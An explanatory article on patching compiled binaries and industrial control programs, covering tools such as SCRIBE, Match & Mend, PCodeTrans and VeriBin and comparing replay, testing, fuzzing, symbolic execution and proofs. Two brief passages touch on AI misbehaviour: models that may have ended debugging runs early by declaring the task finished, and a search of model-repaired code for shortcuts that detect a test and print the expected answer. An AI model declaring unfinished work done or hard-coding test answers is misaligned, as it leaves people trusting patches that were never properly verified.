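# Language-model security patches for binaries and industrial control programs, and how they are checked

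## Binaries, control programs and what it means to check a patch

A security patch is a change to a program that removes a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker can use to crash the program, read its data or take control of it. Programmers normally change the source code, the text they wrote, and then run a compiler to translate it into machine instructions. The compiled file, called the binary, is what a laptop, a router or a factory controller runs. When the source is missing, or the tools that once compiled it no longer work, a repair has to start from the binary. Engineers have long done this by hand, and researchers now also give parts of the job to large language models. In either case, someone has to verify that the patch works.

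### Why some repairs start from the binary

*SCRIBE* (Dai, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for patching decompiled code, describes products that their vendors have abandoned and commercial programs that contain a copy of someone else's library with a known flaw. A fix for the library may exist but be unusable because the program depends on one old version, the compiler and operating system used to build it are obsolete, or the vendor has customized the library so heavily that the public fix no longer fits.

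Devices also lose support as they age. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines a router or firewall as unsupported once its manufacturer stops monitoring it for defects and stops issuing fixes. The agencies advise owners to replace such devices, and binary patching is for owners who cannot replace them yet or at all.

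Dragos (2026), a company that specializes in the security of industrial systems, reported that 26% of advisories for industrial equipment in 2025 contained no patch or mitigation from the vendor. In a briefing for the oil and gas industry, Dragos applies the same 26% to advisories that had no patch "when announced", so vendors may have patched some of these later. A blog post, Dragos' *Launched*, gives 25%. On any of these readings, about a quarter of the advisories reached plant owners with no vendor patch to install.

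According to DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, engineers handle such cases in old military systems by working out the structure of the binary, then writing, analyzing and testing a patch by hand, with little assurance that the system will still work afterwards. In response, the agency started a research program on small, targeted binary patches. According to DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025), an overview of the resulting tools, the patches come with proofs that the system keeps its original functions, which cuts the time for testing and deployment from months to days.

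Even a vendor with ample resources sometimes edits a binary directly. In November 2017 Microsoft patched Equation Editor, an Office component built in November 2000. Kolsek (2017), in *Did Microsoft Just Manually Patch Their Equation Editor Executable?*, compared the old and new files and found every function at its old address, although the amount of code in several of them had changed. Because a compiler would have moved the functions, Kolsek concluded that someone had overwritten the instructions by hand. In one function, they had added a length check while making the code 14 bytes shorter. Kolsek could only speculate about the reason. A popular guess among the post's readers, that Microsoft had lost the source code, is unconfirmed.

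### What compilation discards and a decompiler recovers

*A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) reviews 405 studies and lists what is lost when source code is compiled into a binary: the names of variables and functions, the comments, and most of the information about types, that is, whether a stretch of memory holds a number, text or a record with several fields. Loops and conditions become jumps between addresses, and a record survives only as a pattern of reads and writes at fixed distances from a starting point. Optimization obscures the original structure further, since the compiler may copy one function's body into another or unroll a loop into a straight run of instructions. Many different source programs can produce the same binary, so no tool can in general recover the one the programmer wrote.

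Vendors commonly strip the file as well. Stripping deletes the symbol table, which lists the names and addresses of functions and global variables, and the debugging information, which links machine instructions to lines of source. The program runs without either. *SK2Decompile* (2025) shows the same program decompiled from unstripped and stripped files. The first output has function names such as `increment_cycle_stats`, while the second has names built from memory addresses.

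A decompiler such as Ghidra or Hex-Rays turns a binary back into approximate C. It decodes the instructions, converts them to an intermediate form, reconstructs loops and conditions from the jumps, and infers types. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) lists visible signs that the inference has failed: placeholder types such as `undefined4`, invented names such as `uVar1`, bare numerical offsets and code full of `goto` statements. An analyst can read such code, but a compiler often rejects it. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only half of the code from Hex-Rays, the best performer in that comparison, was syntactically correct.

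Language models produce cleaner text, with plausible names and tidy loops, but Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK: Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?* that a model can write flawless-looking code that subtly departs from the behavior of the binary. In their tests on 45,000 samples, the leading methods also did worse on Thumb-2, an instruction set common in small embedded devices, than on standard ones. The usual evaluations don't establish whether recovered code behaves like the binary. Shimane and colleagues found that 89 of 116 machine-learning studies compared their output with a reference item by item, and that far fewer ran the recovered code to test it. If a patch adds a length check based on the decompiled text, the check will be correct in the binary only if the text correctly identifies which value is the length.

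### How a PLC differs from an ordinary computer

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machinery such as pumps, valves and assembly lines. It works in a scan cycle, in which it reads its inputs, runs its program once, writes its outputs and starts again, at intervals often measured in milliseconds. Villa, Doumanidis and colleagues (2025) stress in *ICSQuartz* that this affects the search for bugs, because variables are initialized only once and each later cycle inherits the values left by the previous one until the PLC shuts down. A crash may therefore depend on what happened in earlier cycles, and to reproduce one that occurs in the thousandth cycle, an investigator has to run the 999 before it.

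The program that a plant engineer writes for a PLC is called control logic and is separate from the firmware that the vendor supplies with the device. Engineers write control logic in the IEC 61131-3 standard languages, such as Structured Text, which resembles ordinary programming languages. They compile it with the PLC vendor's own compiler, often into a proprietary format. *SoK: Attacks on Industrial Control Logic and Formal Verification-Based Defenses* explains that Siemens S7 controllers interpret a bytecode called MC7, while CODESYS, a software stack that many hardware vendors adapt, produces native machine code. Both kinds of control logic depend on the runtime, vendor software that starts the logic in each cycle and delivers the sensor readings. Standard analysis tools are built for Windows or Linux files, so they cannot load such a program directly or run it without the runtime. Structured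 Text, like C, also lets a program read or write past the end of an array, and Villa and colleagues note that vendor libraries include memory-copying functions with no bounds check.

Stopping a PLC is expensive. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, explains that plants must often plan outages days or weeks ahead, that rebooting a component is usually not acceptable, and that both the vendor and the plant operator need to test an update thoroughly before it is installed. Industrial equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five for typical office technology, and many installations run operating systems that no longer get patches. Any instructions a patch adds must also fit within the scan cycle's maximum length. The difficulty of stopping a PLC explains the interest in hotpatches, which change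 a running program without restarting it and are used by ICSPatch, a research system for compiled control logic.

### Checking a patch, from replay to proof

A small example helps to separate what the various checks can establish. Suppose that a function copies n bytes of an incoming message into a buffer of 64 bytes, where n is an unsigned number that the sender controls. Nothing compares n with 64. The known crash uses n = 100, and someone proposes this patch:

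```c
char buffer[64];

if (n >= 100)
    return;                   /* the patch */
memcpy(buffer, message, n);   /* copies n bytes */
```

The simplest check is replay, in which a tester runs the patched program on the proof-of-concept input that triggered the vulnerability. Here, n = 100 meets the new condition, so the function returns early and doesn't crash. A patch that fails replay is wrong. For an edited binary, a pass also shows that the file still loads and runs. But replay tests only one input, so a pass doesn't show whether the program handles n = 99 correctly.

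A test suite is a collection of inputs with known correct outputs, and its main use here is to catch patches that break legitimate uses of the program. A patch that refused every message would pass replay but fail a test in which ten bytes should arrive in the buffer. But test authors mostly cover legitimate uses, so a suite is unlikely to include an 80-byte message for a 64-byte buffer.

Fuzzing tests code with generated inputs, usually in very large numbers. It needs a harness, a small program that feeds each input to the code under test and records the result. The harness should check for more than crashes, because an overflow does not always cause one. At n = 65, the copy writes one byte too many, and that byte may land in unused space. Villa and colleagues point out that earlier PLC fuzzers relied on the operating system to report memory faults, so they missed stray writes within the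 program's valid memory. A common remedy is to compile the program with extra checks that report any access outside a buffer, though this is much harder without the source code.

How quickly fuzzing exposes the bad patch depends on the range of n. If n is a single byte, 35 of its 256 values (65 to 99) pass the patch and overflow the buffer, so random choice will hit one within a few tries. If n is a 32-bit number, the chance of hitting one of those 35 values is about one in 123 million per try. Practical fuzzers improve on these odds by making small changes to known inputs and by favoring inputs that reach new code. When fuzzing finds a failure, it supplies an input that anyone can replay. A run that finds no failure is weaker evidence, since it covers only the inputs tried. For control logic, the harness must also supply sequences of inputs. If n were a counter that rose from zero by one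 in each scan cycle, the buffer would overflow in the sixty-fifth cycle, and a harness that restarted the program after every cycle would never reach the overflow.

Symbolic execution runs the program with an unknown in place of n. At each branch it records the condition for taking each side, so every path yields a formula over the inputs. In the example, execution reaches the copy only if n < 100, and an overflow requires n > 64. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, bit strings or arrays has a solution. Given "n < 100 and n > 64", it can return n = 65, a new failing input that refutes the patch. If the patch instead refuses every n above 64, the formula becomes "n ≤ 64 and n > 64". The solver then determines in a single check that no solution exists among all four billion values of a 32-bit n.

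The answer holds only for the program as the formula describes it. If n were a signed number, −1 would satisfy n ≤ 64, but `memcpy` would treat the same bits as a very large positive length. A formula that treats n as an ideal whole number would miss this conversion, which a formula over the actual 32 bits would catch.

Four candidate patches show how the checks divide the work:

| The patch refuses the copy when | Replay of n = 100 | Tests with n = 10 and n = 64 | Solver: an accepted n above 64? |
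|---|---|---|---|
| always | passes | fails both | none exists |
| n ≥ 100 | passes | passes both | yes, e.g. 65 |
| n ≥ 64 | passes | fails at n = 64 | none exists |
| n > 64 | passes | passes both | none exists |

*(State of) The Art of War*, by Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues, presents a short program that copies data into a 32-byte buffer in three places. One copy overflows only when an input number equals a single 32-bit value, which random fuzzing will hardly ever hit but a solver can derive from the condition. Another is safe because the only length that meets its conditions is 17. Symbolic execution should be able to prove this, whereas a cruder analysis might raise a false alarm. The remaining copy overflows after a loop that inspects 100 characters. Each character can send execution either way, so the number of paths grows exponentially. Symbolic execution will probably not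 reach this overflow, but fuzzing should find it. The ordering from replay to symbolic execution therefore ranks methods by what a completed check establishes, and does not predict which will find a given bug first.

Symbolic execution also needs a model of everything the program interacts with. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues note that Linux has over three hundred system calls, and that for its 2016 contest of automated hacking and patching systems, DARPA built an operating system with only seven. To limit the work, analysts often examine one function in isolation. The solver may then return a failing value such as n = 65 even though every caller in the real program passes at most 32, so an analyst has to check whether that value can occur.

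A proof shows that a property holds for every input and every path, including paths through loops. The control-logic *SoK* describes two main methods. Model checking efficiently searches a given system for violations of the specification. Theorem proving deduces the property from logical formulas and usually takes considerable manual effort. In the loop-free example, the solver's "no solution" is already a proof about the function. A PLC program repeats indefinitely, so a proof about it must also show that if the property holds after one scan cycle, it still holds after the next.

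Every proof is about a stated property, and a patch needs at least two such properties. The copy must never write more than 64 bytes, and for every n up to 64 the function must do what it did before. The patch that refuses n ≥ 100 preserves the old behavior but still lets the copy write too much when n is between 65 and 99. A patch that refuses everything prevents the overflow but breaks the function. DARPA says the proofs in its program are about preserving the system's original functions. Such a proof is valuable to the operator of a vehicle or a power plant, but it does not by itself show that the vulnerability is gone.

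### Superficial and root-cause patches

The patch that refuses n ≥ 100 is a superficial patch because it stops the observed failure but leaves the defect reachable by another route. The defect is that the program doesn't compare n with the size of the buffer. A root-cause patch adds that comparison, so no input can trigger the overflow.

The line can be harder to draw in a larger program, such as Equation Editor. Microsoft's hand-made patch blocked the file that the security firm Embedi had reported. Kolsek counted six new length checks in two functions. Only one of the checks stopped Embedi's file, and Kolsek believed that Microsoft had added the others as a precaution. Yet Kolsek (2018) reports that a different file, which Kolsek's team had made before Embedi published its own, still crashed the patched program. The update cut an overlong font name to 256 bytes, but later code copied the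 shortened name into a 32-byte buffer.

Kolsek called this a new vulnerability and accepted that the update had fixed the reported one. One could equally say that the underlying defect was the program's failure to check the length of the font name, and that the update fixed this in some places but not in another. Either way, the updated program would have passed a test that replayed Embedi's file, yet it was still open to attack through the same field. In January 2018 Microsoft gave up on repairing the component and removed it from Office. Mertens (2025), in *CVE-2017-11882 Will Never Die*, found attackers still using the original flaw to spread malware in August 2025.

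## SCRIBE: language models patch decompiled code

Decompile-patch-recompile lets the repairer work in C instead of editing machine instructions by hand, as was done with Equation Editor. A decompiler turns the vulnerable function into C, a programmer or language model edits it, a compiler translates it back, and a tool inserts the result into the original binary. SCRIBE, which Dai and colleagues built, corrects many of the decompiler's errors during this process. To test it, they had 18 people and three language models write patches with and without it.

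### Recompiling only the faulty function

Reiter, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Binary Programs via Partially Recompilable Decompilation*, describe a forerunner called PRD. A patch usually concerns one function or a few, so PRD recompiles only those. They found that Hex-Rays could turn only 2 of 114 test programs into C that compiled in full. Single functions compiled more often, at a rate of 79% for C programs from DARPA's 2016 contest and 22% for a set of Linux programs with artificially inserted bugs. Of the functions that PRD recompiled, 93% still passed the program's tests once they were back in the binary.

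PRD appends the new function to the binary and overwrites the start of the old one with a detour, a few instructions that jump to the new code. The new code must still call functions and use variables in the old program, so PRD passes it their addresses as extra parameters. In *PCodeTrans*, Cui, Gao and colleagues (2026) object that this requires fragile, processor-specific assembly code and distorts the C that a language model would have to read.

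Reiter and colleagues paired PRD with two older repair programs, GenProg and Prophet, rather than a language model. These programs try many small edits, such as deleting a statement or copying one from elsewhere, and keep those that pass the tests. The two programs stopped the known attack in 85 of 148 cases from the contest, including 20 that the winning system had failed to patch.

Some of these patches were superficial. In one case, the search made the program push an opening parenthesis onto its stack of operators, so that the next step ended in an error. This blocked the known exploit but left the defect in place. In another program, the search removed the defect by deleting the faulty line that made a pointer invalid. Reiter and colleagues also describe a PDF tool in which recompilation alone closed a vulnerability. Hex-Rays had generated many extra local variables for the function,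 which changed its memory layout, and a tester who replayed the crash would have mistaken this accident for a fix.

Decompiler errors also limited the repair programs. On a sample of 21 programs, GenProg and Prophet found 18 candidate patches in decompiled functions, but 34 when Reiter and colleagues gave them the original source of the same functions.

### Transplanting a known fix

When a corrected version of a vulnerable library already exists, a tool can copy the correction into the vulnerable version without generating C code or using a language model. *Match & Mend* (Jänich, Sievers and Kinder, July 2026) presents such a tool for Linux-based routers, cameras and similar devices with 32-bit ARM processors.

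The user compiles the corrected library and names the affected function. Match & Mend compares the corrected function with the one in the device's library, block by block, where a block is a run of instructions with no jump in the middle. It treats blocks that differ only in addresses as identical. The tool copies everything from the first differing block to the last into added space in the device's library and inserts a jump to it. The copied instructions still point to addresses in the corrected library, so the tool traces how the code computes each address and solves the resulting equations for constants that lead to the right place in the device's library.

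Jänich and colleagues tested SCRIBE on 14 vulnerabilities from MAGMA, a benchmark of libraries with known bugs. They compiled each vulnerable library at three optimization levels, which gave 42 binaries, and counted a patch as successful if the proof-of-concept input no longer triggered the bug and the library still passed its tests. SCRIBE succeeded on 32 of the 42 (76%). In an earlier version of the paper, Jänich and colleagues (2025) reported success on 90 of 108 binaries (83%). Of the 108, 69 had no proof-of-concept input and were counted as patched if the tests passed. Only 29 binaries passed a replay of the proof-of-concept input, so at least 61 of the 90 successes showed only that the library still worked.

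The same reservation applies to their results on real firmware. Across 30 firmware images from four manufacturers, the tool patched 126 of 131 vulnerable libraries (96%), and all 126 passed their tests. Jänich and colleagues had no proof-of-concept inputs for these devices and acknowledge that the tests cannot directly confirm that a vulnerability is gone. The 96% therefore mainly measures how often the tool could apply a patch without breaking the library. It also covers only six different vulnerabilities, which recur across the images.

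### From decompiled text to C that compiles

SCRIBE's user can make any change that C can express, so SCRIBE does not need a corrected binary to copy from. It first decompiles the functions the patch must change, using Hex-Rays or Ghidra. It also records the addresses of functions and global variables in the original binary, and the position of each local variable on the stack, the memory where a running function keeps its temporary data.

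To make the text compile, SCRIBE next removes symbols that C does not allow in names, rewrites declarations such as `int[10] var` as `int var[10]`, and supplies definitions for types that decompilers introduce, such as `DWORD`. Some decompiled functions contain a pseudo-instruction that reads a stack canary, a secret value that a program places on the stack to detect overflows. SCRIBE replaces the pseudo-instruction with real assembly code, so the recompiled function keeps this protection.

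Mismatches in a function's parameters need more care. For example, a decompiler may give a function two parameters but show a call that passes it three. SCRIBE deliberately errs on the side of too many. On the processors in question, the first few arguments are passed in registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor, and a function ignores any register it doesn't need. If the recompiled code passed too few arguments, the called function would read whatever value an earlier operation had left in the register. For the same reason, SCRIBE avoids declaring a function as returning nothing when its callers might expect a result.

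For Hex-Rays, it is enough to decompile each function before the functions that call it. But Ghidra's output can give the same function different parameters at different calls, so Dai and colleagues modified the Clang compiler to accept a separate version of the function's type at each call.

### Why a correct fix can still corrupt memory

C that compiles can still place data in the wrong part of memory. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a function from BLAKE2b, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file. The function fills in a 64-byte structure of settings and passes the structure's address to a second function, which reads all 64 bytes. Hex-Rays did not recognize the structure and produced seven separate arrays:

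| Bytes of the structure | Contents in the source code | Decompiled variable |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | digest length, key length, fan-out, depth | `v4` |
| 4–7 | leaf length | `v5` |
| 8–11 | node offset | `v6` |
| 12–17 | output length, node depth, inner length | `v7` |
| 18–31 | reserved | `s` |
| 32–47 | salt | `v9` |
| 48–63 | personalization | `v10` (first 16 bytes) |

The decompiled code accurately describes the original binary. It writes the right values to the right variables and passes the address of `v4` to the second function. In the original binary, the other six arrays directly follow `v4` in memory, so the second function can read the complete structure from that address.

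The compiler has no information that the arrays belong together, and C allows it to place separate variables anywhere. When Dai and colleagues recompiled the function without SCRIBE, the compiler put the four bytes of `v4` at the far end of the function's stack area and the next array 56 bytes before it. The second function then read four correct bytes followed by 60 bytes of unrelated data, so the program computed wrong fingerprints. A function that writes through such an address overwrites whatever is stored there. A programmer could therefore add a correct check to the decompiled code and get a program that corrupts its own memory.

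SCRIBE forces each variable back to its original stack position. Clang uses a set of components called LLVM, which normally chooses stack positions late in compilation. LLVM also has "fixed" objects for data that must sit at a prescribed position, such as arguments that a caller has placed on the stack. Just before LLVM assigns positions, SCRIBE converts the original function's variables into fixed objects at their old offsets. The C code still contains seven separate arrays, but they occupy the same 64 consecutive bytes as before, so SCRIBE doesn't have to reconstruct the original structure.

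Certain fast instructions require addresses that are multiples of 16, but an original variable may not be at such an address. SCRIBE keeps the original variables at their exact positions and lets LLVM place new ones according to its usual alignment rules. It also makes every true-or-false variable one byte, because C leaves that size to the compiler and a larger one could make neighboring variables overlap.

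### Putting the function back

A linker normally joins compiled pieces of a program and fills in the addresses they use to refer to each other. Here only the new function needs to be linked, because the rest of the program is already fixed in the binary. SCRIBE therefore writes a linker script that lists the known addresses, such as 0x401050 for `printf`. The linker uses this list to connect the new function to the old program, without the extra parameters that PRD needed.

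SCRIBE inserts the new function without moving anything else in the program. If the new function is no larger than the old one, SCRIBE overwrites the old one. Otherwise, it uses unused padding in the file or, if the padding is too small, adds a new segment. In either of these last two cases, it places a jump instruction, called a trampoline, at the old function's address to send execution to the new code.

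The trampoline also keeps function pointers working. These are addresses of functions that a program stores as data and calls later. In a binary, such an address looks like any other number, so a tool can't reliably find and update every copy. The trampoline makes this unnecessary because the old address still leads to the right function. New text strings and the tables of jump targets that compilers create for `switch` statements go into the binary along with the function.

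### How often recompiled functions work

Dai and colleagues evaluated SCRIBE on Coreutils, the standard Linux command-line tools, and on programs from DARPA's contest, each compiled at four optimization levels. They decompiled each function in turn, recompiled it without a patch, put it back in the binary and ran all of the program's tests. Any test failure therefore had to come from the decompilation or recompilation.

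| Decompiler and programs | Functions that recompile | Pass tests with syntax corrections only | Pass tests with all of SCRIBE's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays, average | 84.1% | 66.2% | 80.7% |
| Hex-Rays, Coreutils, no optimization | 90.4% | 77.4% | 89.2% |
| Hex-Rays, Coreutils, standard optimization (-O2) | 73.2% | 57.2% | 69.2% |
| Ghidra, average | 49.4% | 43.3% | 46.5% |

For Hex-Rays, SCRIBE repaired about 81% of the functions that compiled but failed a test. The averages weight the eight combinations of program set and optimization level equally. The row for standard optimization (-O2) is probably the better guide to repairs in the field, since Dai and colleagues describe it as the usual setting for real programs. At that level, about three in ten Coreutils functions either did not compile or failed a test. Ghidra's results are much worse, mainly because its output departs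 from standard C in many ways, such as using seven-bit integers. Dai and colleagues handled only the most common of these departures.

Most functions in these experiments contained several errors, so Dai and colleagues did not try to measure each correction's separate effect. The memory-related corrections together produced the gain from 66.2% to 80.7%, and it is unclear how much of it comes from the stack layout.

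Most of the remaining failures come from decompiler errors that SCRIBE cannot correct. For instance, on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, a function can return a structure of two eight-byte values in two registers. Hex-Rays sometimes detects only one of them, so the decompiled code loses half of the result. In other functions, it gets the sizes of many variables wrong. Such errors become more common as the compiler optimizes more heavily.

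Dai and colleagues then tested SCRIBE on real vulnerabilities. They searched ten years of published vulnerabilities in Coreutils and five years in Binutils, a collection of tools for working with binaries, and kept the 14 for which they could reproduce a crash from a public input. They patched 13 with SCRIBE, and in each case the input no longer crashed the program and the program passed its tests. The patched functions ranged from 64 to 2,145 lines. The one failure involved an unusual use of a function pointer that SCRIBE does not yet handle.

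Dai and colleagues wrote each patch by hand in less than five minutes, but they only needed to reproduce the official source-code fix in the decompiled text. They also had language models write patches from the same fixes. Some of these needed small manual corrections, after which the team judged them equivalent to the manual patches. Others can check this with the public code, purseclab's *SCRIBE Can Recompile and Inject Binary Edits*, which includes the official fix, the manual patch, the model's patch, the crash input and the test script for each case.

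### Eighteen people and three models

For a controlled comparison, Dai and colleagues chose three of the 13 vulnerabilities they had patched. The easy one was a mistyped variable name. The medium one required removing redundant code that reallocated a buffer. The hard one required checking that a pointer was not null before using it. In the source code, this check refers to a field by name, `spec_var->file`, but the decompiled text has only `v37[2]`, so the patcher had to work out which number matched which field.

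The 18 participants had to understand basic C and know how to read a source-code patch, but they didn't need experience with decompilers. Everyone attempted each vulnerability twice, once with SCRIBE and once without, in random order, with a 30-minute limit per attempt. They received the binary, the official source fix, the decompiled text of the vulnerable function, a script that recompiled their edited text and inserted it into the binary, and a test script. They could also use the internet and install any tools.

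The language models were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They received the same materials and could propose patches, run tests, decompile functions and execute commands, including debugger commands. Each model had three tries per vulnerability in each condition, with up to 30 patch attempts and 30 minutes per try.

| Who wrote the patch | With SCRIBE | Without SCRIBE | Average effort without SCRIBE |
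|---|---|---|---|
| 18 people | 54 of 54 | 2 of 54 | usually the full 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 30 patches, 19 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 6 patches, 3 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 6 patches, 6 minutes |

With SCRIBE, the models usually succeeded with their first patch and took 12 to 40 seconds on average. The participants averaged about two minutes on two of the vulnerabilities and five on the third.

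The choice of vulnerabilities strongly influenced these results. All three came from the set that SCRIBE had already handled, so a patch with SCRIBE was known to be possible. Dai and colleagues also knew that the easy and hard vulnerabilities would cause stack corruption without SCRIBE's layout correction. Only two participants succeeded without SCRIBE, both on the medium vulnerability, in about 16 and 18 minutes. In the larger evaluation, syntax corrections alone were enough for about two-thirds of the functions that Hex-Rays decompiled. A random selection of vulnerabilities would probably have produced more successes without SCRIBE and some failures with it.

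The models were also given the official fix and only had to translate it into the decompiler's vocabulary, without having to find the vulnerability, locate the function or decide on a remedy. The 27 successes show that three models could reliably translate three short fixes, with three repetitions of each. The experiment did not test how well the models would devise a fix for a vulnerability that nobody has patched. Dai and colleagues expect new vulnerabilities, and patches that span several functions, to be harder for both people and models.

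A patch counted as successful if it passed the tests. Since the models were copying the official fix, a faithful translation would be as good as the original, and the main risk is a mistranslation that still passes the tests. In the hard example, a patch that checked `v37[4]` instead of `v37[2]` would still compile, but it would check the wrong field.

### Why the models gave up correct patches

People working without SCRIBE rarely got stuck on writing the patch. They took two to five minutes on average to produce a first version, only a minute or two longer than with SCRIBE. According to Dai and colleagues, both the participants and the models usually started with a patch that matched the official fix, but it then failed the test.

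Recompilation caused the failure. The patched function contained the right check, but its variables had moved, and the program crashed or gave wrong results. A mistake in the edit seemed the obvious explanation to someone who had just edited the function. People began to doubt correct patches, and the models replaced theirs with progressively worse ones. Neither group identified the real cause, even though both had a debugger. In the survey afterwards, participants most often cited the difficulty of finding out why a patch was wrong.

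GPT-5 used all 30 attempts every time, while Claude and Gemini averaged about six. Claude and Gemini's average times are too short for any of their runs to have reached the 30-minute limit, but they may have ended runs by calling a function that declares the task finished. Their scores of zero therefore partly reflect stopping early. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones are considerably better at long debugging tasks.

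Other experiments suggest that the models needed to know what caused the failure. Cui and colleagues built PCodeTrans, which gives language models much more specific feedback when a decompiled function behaves incorrectly. It loads the recompiled function into the running original program, leaving the rest of the program unchanged, and runs the official tests. If a test fails, a memory checker looks for invalid accesses in the new function. If it finds none, the system runs the original and the replacement side by side, pauses both at corresponding points and compares the values of their variables. The model then receives a report of where the values differed.

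With at most three such rounds per function, the models corrected 77% of the faulty functions that the tests found in Coreutils and 80% in Binutils. After these repairs, more than 99.5% of all functions passed the tests. The figure for stripped binaries was over 96%. These percentages are somewhat inflated because a function that no test runs counts as correct, as Cui and colleagues point out. SCRIBE's function-level results have the same weakness, although Dai and colleagues chose programs whose test suites cover much of the code.

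In *Recompilation Is Not Enough*, Huang, Liu and Chi (2026) attempted the harder task of repairing whole decompiled programs. They first used a language model and a set of fixed rules to address compiler errors. Once a program compiled, they gave the model short summaries of how the program's output differed from what the tests expected. Of 104 Coreutils programs, 91 eventually passed the selected tests, 9 never compiled, and 4 compiled but kept failing. One program ran and passed some quick checks but failed three of its five official tests until two more rounds of repair fixed all three. They also searched the repaired code for shortcuts, such as a branch that detects a particular test and prints the expected answer.

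This is a large advance on the 2 complete programs out of 114 that Reiter and colleagues could recompile in 2024, though the programs differ and Huang and colleagues had additional data extracted from the binaries. They did not test the rules and the model separately, so it is hard to tell how much the model contributed.

Both studies indicate that language models can repair decompilation errors when the feedback points to them. Unless they investigated further, the models in SCRIBE's trial were shown only that a test had failed, and either their patch or the recompilation could have caused the failure. SCRIBE makes recompilation a much less likely cause before a model starts. PCodeTrans is designed only to reproduce the original program's behavior. A security patch changes that behavior on purpose, so a comparison with the original will show differences even when the patch is correct, and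 someone has to decide which differences are intended.

### What SCRIBE leaves unchecked

Dai and colleagues tested SCRIBE only on binaries for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors. They designed it to work on other processors too, but unstable tests and slow emulation hindered an evaluation on ARM, the processor family in many of the routers and cameras that Match & Mend targets. Recompiled functions also tend to be larger than the originals, which can be a problem on devices with little memory. All the programs in the evaluation have public source code, which made official fixes and extensive test suites available, but the owner of an abandoned commercial program may have neither.

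SCRIBE relies on tests to establish that a recompiled function still does its job. It replaces the entire function even when the patch changes a single line, so a decompiler error anywhere in the function's few hundred lines can introduce a new fault. If the error affects a case that no test covers, the patched program will pass every check that Dai and colleagues applied. They propose fuzzing and symbolic tools such as VeriBin as stronger checks, but expect connecting these older tools to SCRIBE to take substantial engineering.

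## VeriBin: checking a changed binary with symbolic execution

A device maker that receives a patched binary from a supplier has to judge whether it will still do what the old version did. Tests can show this only for the inputs they cover. *VERIBIN* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, NDSS 2025) presents a tool that compares the two binaries by symbolic execution and needs no source code. The tool is one of the stronger checks that Dai and colleagues proposed for SCRIBE's recompiled functions.

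VeriBin classifies a patch as "Safe to Apply" if the patch preserves the program's intended behavior. Wu and colleagues stress that this label does not mean the patch removes the vulnerability.

### Four properties of a safe patch

Many security patches only add a check that rejects bad input. In 2020, Machiry and colleagues used this observation in SPIDER, a tool that examines source-code patches. VeriBin applies a similar test to binaries. It sorts the paths through a function into valid paths, on which the function does its job, and error paths, on which it rejects the input, for instance by returning an error code. The patched function may reject inputs that the original accepted, but it must behave as before for every input it still accepts.

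Wu and colleagues divide this rule into four properties:

| Property | Exact requirement | Example of a patch that fails |
|---|---|---|
| P1: non-increasing input space | Every input that takes a valid path in the patched function also takes a valid path in the original | One that weakens an existing check |
| P2: equivalent memory writes | On valid inputs, both versions write the same values to the same addresses outside the function's own stack area | One that overwrites a global variable |
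| P3: equivalent return value | On valid inputs, both versions return the same value | One that returns the wrong length to the caller |
| P4: equivalent function calls | On valid inputs, both versions call the same functions with the same arguments | One that drops a necessary call or adds a call to hidden code |

A legitimate fix can also fail one of the checks. Wu and colleagues give an example from FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Under certain conditions, the old code returned an out-of-memory error if at least one of two size values was zero. The corrected code returns the error only if both are nonzero. Some requests that used to end in an error now succeed, so P1 fails even though the programmers intended the change. A patch that fails a property therefore needs a closer look, but it isn't necessarily wrong.

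### Exploring one function at a time

The user gives VeriBin both binaries and the addresses of the functions that the patch changed. BinDiff, which matches functions and blocks across two binaries, can usually find these addresses. Its results needed no human correction in 81% of the test cases. VeriBin does not handle patches that add or remove whole functions, because these would require analyzing the entire program.

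VeriBin uses under-constrained symbolic execution, which starts at the entry point of the changed function. Ordinary symbolic execution starts at the beginning of the program and has to work through everything that happens before that function runs. VeriBin instead treats the function's arguments and the global variables as unknowns. The method is called under-constrained because the rest of the program may restrict these values in ways that the analysis doesn't account for.

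When the function calls another one, VeriBin records the called function and its arguments instead of following the call. It treats the result as an unknown that depends only on the called function and its arguments, so if both versions make the same call, they get the same unknown result. VeriBin also assumes that the called function may change any data whose address it receives.

VeriBin drops any path that an SMT solver finds impossible. For each remaining path, it records the path's condition, the values in registers and memory, and the function calls.

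### A worked example

Wu and colleagues explain the procedure with a short function that stores a number in an array of 1,024 entries. The original rejects indexes of 1,024 and above but accepts negative ones, which lead to memory in front of the array. The patch adds the missing condition:

```c
int data[1024];

int foo(int a, int b) {
    if (a >= 1024 || a < 0)    /* the patch adds "a < 0" */
        return -1;
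    data[a] = bar(b);
    return 0;
}
```

Symbolic execution finds two paths in the original and three in the patched version:

| Version | Condition | What the function does | Kind of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a > 1023 | returns −1 | error |
| Original | a ≤ 1023 | calls `bar(b)`, stores the result in `data[a]`, returns 0 | valid |
| Patched | a > 1023 | returns −1 | error |
| Patched | a ≤ 1023 and a < 0 | returns −1 | error |
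| Patched | a ≤ 1023 and a ≥ 0 | calls `bar(b)`, stores the result in `data[a]`, returns 0 | valid |

VeriBin has to infer which paths are error paths. The two `return` statements are easy to tell apart in source code, but the compiler has merged them into a single exit. VeriBin uses rules of thumb, treating a path as an error path if it calls a function such as `exit` or `abort`, returns a value that usually signals failure, such as a negative number, or is less than 0.8 times as long as the function's average path.

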